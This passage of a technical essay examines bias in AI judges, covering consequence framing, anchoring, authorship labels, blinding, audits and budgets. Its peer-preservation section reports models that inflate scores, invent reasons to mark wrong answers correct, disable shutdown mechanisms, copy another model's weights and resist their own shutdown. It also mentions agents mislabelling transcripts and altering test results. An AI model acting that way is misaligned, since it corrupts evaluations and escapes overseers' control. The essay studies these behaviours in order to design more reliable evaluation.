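Gupta and colleagues report finding no acknowledgement of the framing in any of 4,560 passages of R1-32B's reasoning. They conclude that a pipeline cannot detect this bias from what the judge writes.

They searched for acknowledgements by keyword. The list included "retrain", "decommission" and "millions of users", and a few general phrases such as "I need to be careful". A search like this would miss a remark that the model might be taken offline.

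The exact zero is also surprising because the list contains ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", and thousands of passages about harmful requests should contain a few of these by chance. Perhaps the reasoning was very short, or the search didn't cover all of it. Running the same search on passages known to contain the keywords would show whether the search misses text.

The framing probably didn't affect most of the 4,560 verdicts, and the reasoning for an unaffected verdict would not be expected to mention it. A better test would compare the reasoning for verdicts that changed with the framing to the reasoning for verdicts that changed between two neutral runs.

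In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels giving a response's date or author also changed verdicts, and the judges rarely mentioned the labels in their explanations. So even if judges do fail to mention consequence framing, the omission is not specific to that framing and does not suggest that they are hiding a motive.

### When a low score would shut down another model

The judges in these tests had no history with the candidate and saw one response at a time. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a model learns about its past work with another AI agent and then has to evaluate that agent. The study covered eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody told the models to protect the other agent.

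In one scenario, the model scored 20 of the agent's outputs against a benchmark, knowing that a total below a threshold would lead to the agent's shutdown. The researchers designed the outputs to fail if scored honestly. In another scenario, company guidelines required a grade of C, which also triggered a shutdown. Some models inflated the scores. The measure of inflation subtracts a baseline, which should remove ordinary marking errors.

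The study's best-known figure, up to 99%, is the highest rate across several behaviours, including disabling the shutdown mechanism and copying the other model's weights to another server. It therefore does not show how often models inflate scores. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the agent.

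The output of some of these models, unlike R1-32B's, included a motive. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers correct, and its reasoning included the observation that this would lift the score above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to complete tasks that would shut the other agent down. A pipeline can handle an open refusal more easily than a false score, because the missing verdict is visible.

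*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, used 50 runs per condition. It confirmed that models generally protected an agent more when they had a better history with it, but not the size of the effect. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, so published rates for models behind an API can quickly become outdated.

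The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, it found no significant difference in how much the models protected the person and the AI agent. There were too few runs to rule out a moderate difference, but the result does not support the idea that models are especially loyal to other AI systems.

In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, a 2026 workshop paper, Yang gave four models decisions about shutdown. Mentioning another agent raised the rate at which GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. These figures measure self-preservation and do not measure how accurately a model grades someone else's fixed answers. Yang does report that protecting another model appeared as a separate behaviour, and that one of the three response patterns among the models was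 full compliance.

### Evidence from newer models

The consequence-framing experiment seems to have no published replication on current models. All three of its judges have much stronger successors, and its results don't show whether newer judges would shift their verdicts more or less.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in simulated jobs and found cases in which a model mislabelled transcripts to influence what would happen afterwards. Deliberate mislabelling therefore still occurs in newer models, but the rates they found don't measure how common it is, because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to bring them out. They warn against using these rates to rank models.

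### Why might judges become more lenient?

One possible explanation, that judges protect the candidate, fits only some of the results. It would account for the deployment result, since wide release, like avoiding retraining, is good for the candidate. That result is a "paradox" only if we expect the judge to put users first. However, a protective judge should react most strongly to permanent removal, and the recomputed shift is smaller for decommissioning (−1.3 points) than for retraining (−2.2). A protective judge should also have become more lenient towards refusals on MT-Bench, but the judges became stricter.

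Gupta and colleagues favour a more general explanation, which is that training on human preferences may have made models avoid conflict, so any mention of high stakes softens their verdicts. This fits the similar direction of the three framings, but again not the refusals. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, Llama models leaned towards "yes" and OpenAI's towards "no". That is a reason to doubt that all judges are similarly agreeable, although agreeing with a question's wording is not the same as being kind to a candidate.

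The shifts may also have little to do with consequences. Each framing added two sentences and the words "important context", and two of the three described the task as a safety audit or safety monitoring. The experiment had no control passage of the same length without consequences, so it cannot separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of the extra text. Small changes in wording can matter a lot. When Hwang and colleagues negated the question, Qwen2.5-72B, one of the three judges here, gave contradictory answers on 11% of jailbreak items.

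Evidence from exam marking partly conflicts with this. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) varied one adjective in a grading prompt ("strict", "rigorous" or "fair") and kept the marking rules the same. Across five models, this changed the average marking error by only 0.9 to 2.2 points, in no consistent direction. Adding explicit rules, such as giving no partial credit to programs that do not run, had much larger effects. If irrelevant text pushes different judges in different directions, it is less likely to explain the consistent leniency on HarmBench. But swapping an adjective is a much smaller change than adding two sentences about a safety audit.

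Two extra prompts could help separate these explanations. One would add a passage of the same length about something irrelevant, such as where the developer stores the results. The other would reverse the stakes, so that high scores lead to the candidate's removal.

| Explanation | Irrelevant passage | Low scores lead to removal | High scores lead to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge protects the candidate | No shift | More lenient | Stricter |
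| High stakes make the judge lenient | No shift | More lenient | More lenient |
| Any added text changes verdicts | Some shift | Some shift | Some shift |

This test needs no human labels because it compares each judge with itself, but it needs more borderline responses than the 380 in the original. If 10% of verdicts change at random between runs, about 900 responses would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point shift.

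## How can a pipeline keep such information from its judges?

A pipeline can leave a verdict's consequences, a candidate's name, a date or an earlier score out of the judge's prompt, even if nobody knows why such details shift verdicts. A fact belongs in the prompt if changing it would change the correct verdict under the rubric. For example, the prompt should mention that a chatbot serves children, since that can affect whether its reply is acceptable, but not that the developer plans to retrain low-scoring models, which has no bearing on the reply's quality.

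Blinding then takes six steps:

1. List what the rubric needs, such as the question, the response, the source document and any policy the candidate had to follow.
2. Remove everything else, including consequences, the candidate's name, dates, earlier scores, revision history and file names.
3. Give the responses neutral labels, put them in random order, and store the key outside the prompt.
4. Ask only for a score or verdict, and let software apply the pass mark afterwards. Otherwise the judge can aim for the pass mark, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the shutdown test.
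5. Start a new conversation for each item, so that the judge can't see its earlier verdicts.
6. Read some prompts exactly as the judge receives them, because templates and services can add or drop text.

### Earlier scores

Pipelines that revise a response until it passes often show the judge the previous score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing the old score pulls the new one towards it. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One prompt had no metadata, a second called the text a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from the range below 4, so it revealed nothing about the text. The 192,000 calls returned 185,271 usable scores.

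The table compares the third prompt with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

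The fall in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. The size of the fall is less certain than one would expect from the number of calls, because there were only 20 texts. For Claude, the 95% interval runs from −1.14 to −0.25.

The experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from the earlier score itself, because the third prompt also added an attempt number. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's choice between a 4 and a 5 barely depended on whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27.

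A judge that relies on an earlier low score may be reasonable to do so, since the score could be evidence of poor quality. But if the pipeline then treats the new verdict as independent, it counts the earlier score twice.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by instructing the judge either to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring or to ignore earlier scores and revision metadata. They tested both instructions with GPT-4.1 on one summary and on 441 campaign messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. The judge saw a wrong label with every message. For 222 messages, the label was an older classifier's mistake. For the other 219, the researchers replaced the classifier's correct label with a wrong one.

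| Instruction | Summary: change in score | Classifier's errors corrected, without / with earlier label | Accuracy on the other messages, without / with earlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | 21.6% / 11.3% | 76.3% / 68.5% |
| Analyse step by step | −0.63 | 36.9% / 22.5% | 68.0% / 62.6% |
| Ignore the metadata | −0.46 | 29.7% / 22.5% | 74.4% / 74.4% |

The warning prevented the loss of accuracy on the 219 messages, but it didn't protect the summary score or fully protect the correction of errors. With all three instructions, the judge did at least as well without the earlier label as with it. The researchers call removing the label the direct safeguard. They don't count it among the remedies they tested, but the figures without a label in effect show how a blinded judge performs.

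These results show the harm from wrong labels, which may differ from the net effect of showing the classifier's real labels. Its real labels for the 219 messages were correct, so showing them might have helped.

### Names, dates and file names

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how authorship labels affect the scores given by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The judges scored sets of 20 story elements that models had picked from a fixed list of 200, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had picked them. On a seven-point scale, a set scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt labelled it the judge's own selection than when it labelled it another model's. Which model had actually picked the set made no detectable difference. All ten judges shifted in this direction, although without labels, self-preference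 disappeared once the analysis controlled for quality.

In a second test, the same labels raised the overall scores of research proposals by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered their feasibility scores by 0.12. Because the labels can raise some scores and lower others, subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the bias. The bias is a particular risk when a model reviews its own draft and the prompt identifies the draft's author.

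Dates can have larger effects. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested two judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 58% and 42%. Both judges also tended to prefer answers attributed to people over those attributed to language models, and to prefer either kind over answers of unknown origin. Several of these differences were only 3 to 7 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label.

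The larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found cases where judges did mention the labels in their explanations. These mentions were a poor guide to which labels affected the judges' choices. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's level of education in 76% of its explanations, and Gemma 3 27B did so in 58%. They also mentioned ethnicity in 46% and 25% respectively, although ethnicity labels barely changed their choices. On creative writing, swapping the education labels changed how often Qwen picked the first story by 74 points, but only 13% of its explanations mentioned education.

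Even a file name can change a score. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon four unpublished documents under six file names, such as "Document from Claude". The average effects were all below 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, but differences on a single document reached 0.85. For example, Gemini scored documents "from Chen" 0.05 points lower on average than the same documents "from Sergey", but it scored one document 0.24 points higher and another 0.35 points lower.

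Files with no author label often scored lowest, so a pipeline that removes names from only some responses could disadvantage those responses.

### Auditing the judge with and without a cue

An audit can show which cues affect a particular judge. It runs the same items through several versions of the prompt:

1. Choose several hundred items, including many near the pass mark.
2. Run them with the blinded prompt, then with a neutral sentence added, and then with the cue in its place. The two sentences should have the same length and position.
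3. For labels attached to two responses, also swap the labels.
4. Run every version twice without changing anything.
5. Compare the verdicts item by item.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed judges pairs of equivalent summaries with no labels, true labels, swapped labels, or credible-looking badges that carried no information. Even the badges shifted the verdicts of several of the five small judges, so the audit needs the neutral sentence. The size of the effect is unclear because the main measure is the share of the shift that followed the label, and this can be high even when few verdicts change.

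The repeated runs show how much verdicts vary without any cue. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Rerunning the same set-up moved the overall score by about one point but changed the result (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts.

An invented audit of 900 borderline responses might produce these results:

| Prompts compared | Unsafe, then safe | Safe, then unsafe | Verdicts changed | Net shift in share marked unsafe |
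|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt twice | 36 | 36 | 8.0% | 0 |
| Blinded, then neutral sentence | 42 | 39 | 9.0% | −0.3 points |
| Neutral sentence, then consequence | 72 | 36 | 12.0% | −4.0 points |

McNemar's test, which Gupta and colleagues used on their largest shifts, checks whether the changes lean in one direction. It ignores items whose verdict stayed the same. If b verdicts changed one way and c the other, the test statistic is

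(b − c)² / (b + c)

For the consequence sentence, this is 36² / 108 = 12, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. For the neutral sentence, it is about 0.1.

This test would miss a cue that raises some scores and lowers others, as file names did. Yorke's method catches that kind of effect by counting all changes and subtracting the ordinary variation:

excess changes = share changed between two prompts − average share changed when each prompt is rerun

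If rerunning each prompt in the last row changes 8% of verdicts, the consequence sentence accounts for the 4 points above that rate. In Yorke's experiment, new judging criteria changed 26.9% of outcomes, while rerunning the old and new prompts changed 21.2% and 19.3% respectively. The new criteria's rate was 6.7 points above the average rerun rate, although the overall score barely moved.

The audit should also send text to the judge the same way the pipeline does. When Popov put one document directly in the prompt, Claude scored it 0.69 points higher with Claude's name in the file name than with no name. In a different set-up, where Claude opened uploaded files, the named version scored 0.28 points lower.

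### What a blinded judge can still work out

Deleting sentences about the consequences of a verdict can't stop a judge from inferring them, and Gupta and colleagues warn that such inferences may affect the judge. Their own neutral prompt asked whether an AI-generated response was safe or unsafe, which suggests a safety evaluation. Well-known benchmark questions could give the same hint. A judge might also suspect that the audit is a test and behave differently than in normal use.

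Removing names also leaves each model's style in place. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms, which made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. They then had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style, and this preference increased. They suggest that once style no longer separates the answers, the judge favours the one it agrees with. If so, blinding can't remove that cause, because the judge has to read what the answer claims.

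### When the judge needs the context

Removing too much from a judge's input can do more damage than leaving the cues in. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe an assistant asked about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that its sources didn't give the cost, although one of them gave a price range. A judge given only the reply found no error in three attempts, but it caught the mistake once it was given the sources.

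On a larger set of claims, access to the source raised three judges' balanced accuracy from 57–59% to 78–80%, where 50% is chance. Bad feedback from an uninformed judge can also make responses worse. In a test of instruction following, a model that revised its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task met 70% of the constraints, down from 84% before revision. When told to revise without any feedback, it met 87%.

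However, the judge doesn't need the whole source. With only the most relevant 11%, it kept 98% of its ability to find errors. A short extract is also less likely to contain stray names and dates, but it only helps if whoever selects it includes the relevant passage.

Such information is harder to remove from agent transcripts. Kumar and colleagues note that standard judge templates have no place for the system prompt, the policy or the tools an agent used, so many judges of agents already see too little. Some of this context may also reveal the stakes. For example, an agent might read an email saying that a low test score will lead to its replacement, and then alter its test results. The pipeline can't remove that email without losing evidence the judge needs to understand what the agent did. It can still remove its own statements about consequences, replace model names with placeholders,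 and move all dates by the same number of days, which preserves the order of events.

Some rubrics depend on how serious a harm is or where a model will be used. Advice on drug doses may be acceptable on a service for doctors but unsafe on one for the public. The judge should know who the users are and how to weigh different harms, but it doesn't need to know what will happen to the candidate. Gupta and colleagues' deployment framing mixed information about users with information about consequences by tying the number of users to the candidate's score. If scale matters to the rubric, the pipeline can state a fixed standard for serious harm without linking it to that score.

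Extra context can also correct a judge's mistake. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) measures how often safety verdicts change when the prompt explains a regional term or one newer than the judge's training data. The explanation doesn't alter the correct verdict, but it may help the judge reach it. Counting changed verdicts doesn't show whether they became better or worse, so people need to label some of the items whose verdicts changed.

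### Blinding to consequences is still untested

No published study seems to have tested blinding to consequences as a remedy, and Gupta and colleagues leave it to future work. Deleting a sentence about the consequences that the pipeline itself added restores the neutral prompt and stops that sentence from affecting the verdict. It is unknown whether this makes verdicts more accurate, and whether judges in realistic pipelines infer the consequences anyway. A useful test would compare verdicts with human labels when the prompt states the consequences, when only the material being judged implies them, and when neither hints at them.

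## How should a fixed budget be divided among the defences?

Blinding costs almost nothing because it only removes text from a prompt, so it can be done before spending money on anything else. The other defences compete for the budget. An extra judge adds a cheap verdict on every response, while a human label costs far more but is usually more accurate. Stress tests and better prompts take staff time.

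### What a better prompt buys

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* measured position, length and formatting bias in five judges and compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt. It reports results for five of these methods, and none of the five is a panel of different models. The table shows the five judges' average agreement with the reference verdicts on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and about 200 from LLMBar, the set designed to mislead judges. The combined method asks for reasoning and rubric scores with the answers in both orders, and declares a tie if the two verdicts conflict.

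| Method | Calls per item | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Five-part rubric | 1 | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| Both orders, tie if they conflict | 2 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Combined | 2 | 68.2% | 70.9% |

On MT-Bench, the combination beat each individual measure on average. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, but made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. On LLMBar, it did worse than the plain prompt, and Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 66.5% to 53.5%. People judged 24% of the MT-Bench pairs to be ties, but a tie is always wrong on LLMBar because every pair has a better response. Step-by-step reasoning needed only one call and raised the average score on both benchmarks, although it lowered accuracy in Kohli's language-inference test.

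After correction for multiple testing, three of the 20 comparisons with the plain prompt on MT-Bench still show significant gains in the main analysis, and two do in a simpler paired test. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method cost about $0.001 per comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4 about $0.015. Their scores (71.0% and 69.5%) are too close to separate, so price is the clearer difference. The runs date from April to June 2025, and newer judges may respond differently.

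GPT-4o had almost no length bias with the plain prompt (−0.04), but the combined method made it clearly favour padded answers (+0.28). Anyone who fixes one bias in a pipeline therefore needs to check the others again.

More elaborate prompts can also make judges less accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared a single plain rubric with four more complicated methods. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1's average error was 9.8% of the scale with the plain rubric, 23.5% with the rubric split into separate criteria, and 43.6% with a rubric rewritten by a model. On student essays, these three methods had almost the same error. The study's headline result, an error reduction of 9 to 25 percentage points, mostly measures the value of a better judge, because it compares the tested judges with weaker models that also used the plain rubric.

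The same study tested whether cheap human labels are worth buying. Three people without writing expertise had an average error of 15.9% on the essays, compared with 13.4% for GPT-4.1, which cost less than a thousandth as much. The pilot was small, but labels from people who are less accurate than the judge are a poor basis for correcting it.

### Dividing money between a judge and people

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. The cheap rater scores every response that the pipeline draws, and the expensive rater also scores a random share p of them. The aim is the most precise unbiased estimate of the expensive rater's average score. With a judge and a person as the two raters, the best share is

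p = √[(judge's price / human price) × MSE / (V − MSE)]

where V is the variance of the human scores and MSE is the mean squared difference between the judge's scores and the human ones. If MSE is at least human price / (human price + judge's price) of V, the judge isn't worth its cost and the whole budget should go to people.

Suppose a human label costs $2 and a judge's verdict $0.01. Half the responses should pass, so V is 0.25, and the judge is right on 80% of both good and bad responses. The pipeline turns each verdict into a probability, 0.8 for "pass" and 0.2 for "fail". The MSE is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, so p = √(0.005 × 0.16 / 0.09), or 9.4%. A budget of $1,000 would cover judge verdicts on about 5,000 responses and human labels for 475 of them.

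A judge with 90% accuracy would be worth running on about 8,600 responses, and one with 70% accuracy on only 3,000. The number of human labels rises only from 457 to 485. If each verdict cost $0.50 instead, the 70% judge would not be worth using, because its MSE of 0.21 is above the cut-off of 0.20.

People can also check some responses more often than others. Ideally, the probability of checking a response is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, capped at 100%. In Kohli's MNLI test, the panel was wrong on 9% of its unanimous verdicts and 37% of the rest (calculated by subtraction). Under this rule, people would check disputed verdicts about twice as often as unanimous ones, so they would still check many unanimous verdicts.

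Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both versions on comparisons of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1. Estimating the win rate with a typical error of 5 points cost about 40% as much with varying checks as with the expensive rater alone. However, the expensive rater was another model, and the researchers could estimate the judge's errors from earlier comparisons between other models. When they tested the method without such data, they had the expensive rater score the first 200 items, which reduced the saving. On a question-answering task with real human labels, varying the checks added little to a fixed share, because the judge's uncertainty predicted its errors poorly. A fixed share is therefore a sensible default.

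### Spending $1,000 on 10,000 responses

Suppose a pipeline has 10,000 responses to score at the prices above. Scoring them all with one judge costs $100, and 400 human labels cost $800, which leaves $100 of the budget. Combining the judge's scores with the human labels through prediction-powered inference gives an estimate as precise as one from 611 human labels alone.

| Use of the last $100 | Equivalent human labels |
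|---|---|
| Nothing | 611 |
| The same judge again (error correlation 0.95) | 617 |
| A second judge, error correlation 0.7 | 648 |
| 50 more human labels | 686 |
| A second judge, error correlation 0.4 | 699 |
| A prompt that raises the judge's accuracy to 85% | 755 |
| A second judge with independent errors | 813 |

These figures assume that the judges are equally accurate and that the pipeline averages their verdicts. If one judge's verdicts have a squared correlation of ρ² with the human labels, and two judges' errors have a correlation of φ, the average of k judges has a squared correlation of

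kρ² / [1 + (k − 1)(ρ² + φ(1 − ρ²))]

For a judge with accuracy a on this balanced set, ρ² is (2a − 1)², or 0.36 at 80% accuracy.

A prompt has to raise accuracy by about 3 percentage points to match 50 human labels. The average gains Soumik reported on MT-Bench ranged from 1 to 5 points, so testing a few prompts is reasonable, but a 3-point gain isn't certain. The test also needs labels, and 50 would often be too few to show which of two similar prompts is better.

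The next table compares two ways to spend the full $1,000, on one judge and 450 labels or on three judges and 350 labels. With no judge, the same budget would buy 500 labels.

| Accuracy of each judge | One judge | Three judges, independent errors | Three judges, correlation 0.4 | Three judges, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 531 | 539 | 456 | 430 |
| 80% | 686 | 888 | 657 | 582 |
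| 90% | 1,157 | 1,868 | 1,257 | 1,046 |

If the judges' errors are independent, three judges are a better use of the budget than one, but only barely when each is 70% accurate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, close to Kohli's figures, three judges are slightly worse than one when each is 80% accurate and slightly better when each is 90% accurate. Replacing an 80% judge with a 90% judge at the same price helps far more than either way of splitting the budget.

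### How the purpose changes the split

If the goal is to rank models, the human labels must be split between the candidates. With two candidates and one judge that is 80% accurate, each candidate gets 225 labels, and the 95% interval for the gap between them is ±7.5 points. A 90% accurate judge narrows it to ±5.8. With ten candidates, each gets 45 labels, and the interval for the gap between any two is about ±17 points with the 80% accurate judge, which is too wide to separate similar models. In that case, it is better to spend the money on a more accurate judge that is unrelated to the candidates, and to use the labels mainly to check whether the judge is more lenient with some candidates than with others.

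When the goal is to certify a low rate of harm, it can be better to spend more of the budget on judges. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 responses are harmful, and each judge catches 80% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The pipeline blocks every response that any judge flags. People then check a random sample of the unblocked responses, to show with 95% confidence that less than 1% of all unblocked responses are harmful. Whether they check 350 responses or 450, the sample passes only if none of the responses in it are harmful.

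One judge leaves 20 harmful responses, and a sample of 450 misses all of them about 39% of the time. Three judges whose misses have a correlation of 0.4 leave about 7, if their errors follow the beta distribution used earlier for repeated votes. A sample of 350 then misses all of them about 77% of the time. Three judges are therefore better for this target, though they weren't for estimating an average at 80% accuracy. But they block up to 600 good responses instead of about 200. The three-judge split also can't show that a target of 0.7% is met, because 350 clean labels only rule out rates above 0.85%, while 450 rule out rates above 0.66%.

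When the verdicts are training rewards, correcting the average score doesn't help, so more of the money should go to finding the judge's faults before the candidate exploits them. One possible split is $100 for a judge, $500 for repeated stress tests and $400 for 200 human labels, 50 at each of four points during training. If a flaw has spread to 5% of responses, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one example, though the person checking still has to recognise it.

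### How the defences affect one another

A stress test can make human labels more useful by showing where the judge is weak. Suppose it shows that the judge does badly on long answers with many citations, which make up 10% of the responses. The judge is wrong on 36% of these and on 4% of the others. By the square-root rule, people should check the long answers at three times the rate of the others, since √0.36 is three times √0.04. With 360 labels, that means checking 90 long answers and 270 others, each weighted to correct for its chance of selection. The estimate is then as precise as one from 450 labels chosen purely at random, so the stress test pays for itself if it costs less than 90 labels, or $180.

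A wrong guess about where the judge errs makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every response has some chance of selection. The altered responses from the stress test must stay out of this sample, because they aren't part of what the pipeline scores.

Changing the judge or its prompt makes the old correction invalid. Suppose a judge passes 80% of responses when only 70% deserve to pass, so the pipeline subtracts 10 points. A new prompt then lowers the judge's pass rate to 74%. If the pipeline still subtracts 10 points, it reports 64%, which is further from the correct 70% than the uncorrected 74%.

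The human labels remain valid because they describe the responses, not the judge. Running the new prompt on 450 labelled responses costs $4.50 and gives a new correction. As before, the team must not have used those labels to choose the prompt, and the responses must come from the current candidate. It is therefore cheapest to blind the prompt, run the stress tests, make any repairs and finalise the judge before paying for most of the human labels.

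### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version, and an international guide from July still links to the draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft in November, with comments open until 22 February.

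NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from Princeton University researchers, the draft lists cost control among its design principles and treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated trials to be a basic requirement, and ran each task five times in their own tests of AI agents. Those runs measure how consistent the agents are but don't show whether the judge is accurate.

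The July guide, *Best Practice* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. Australia's AI Safety Institute contributed to it, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources presents it to Australian evaluators in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The guide says evaluators should compare a judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, check the judge for bias and keep its logs. It lists several judges, several rubrics and prediction-powered inference as options to consider.

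The guide doesn't say how many labels to collect or when a second judge is worth paying for. It suggests measuring how well judges agree, but doesn't warn that they may agree because they make the same mistake. Its scope excludes red-team tests and tests of how a model tends to behave. Many safety tests that rely on judges are of the latter kind.

It also advises that evaluators who adjust prompts use 70% to 80% of their test items for tuning and keep 20% to 30% for the final result, though it notes that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. A team that split 450 human labels this way would have only 90 to 135 left to correct the judge's score. With the 80% judge, the 95% interval would widen from ±3.7 points to between ±6.8 and ±8.3.

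The guide describes what evaluators with few resources should prioritise as an open question. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's evaluation institute advises evaluators to decide which results would change their next step and to start with light tests. AISI has also released optstop, a free tool that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise enough. With a model judge, such a stopping rule should use the interval for the corrected score, not the raw score.
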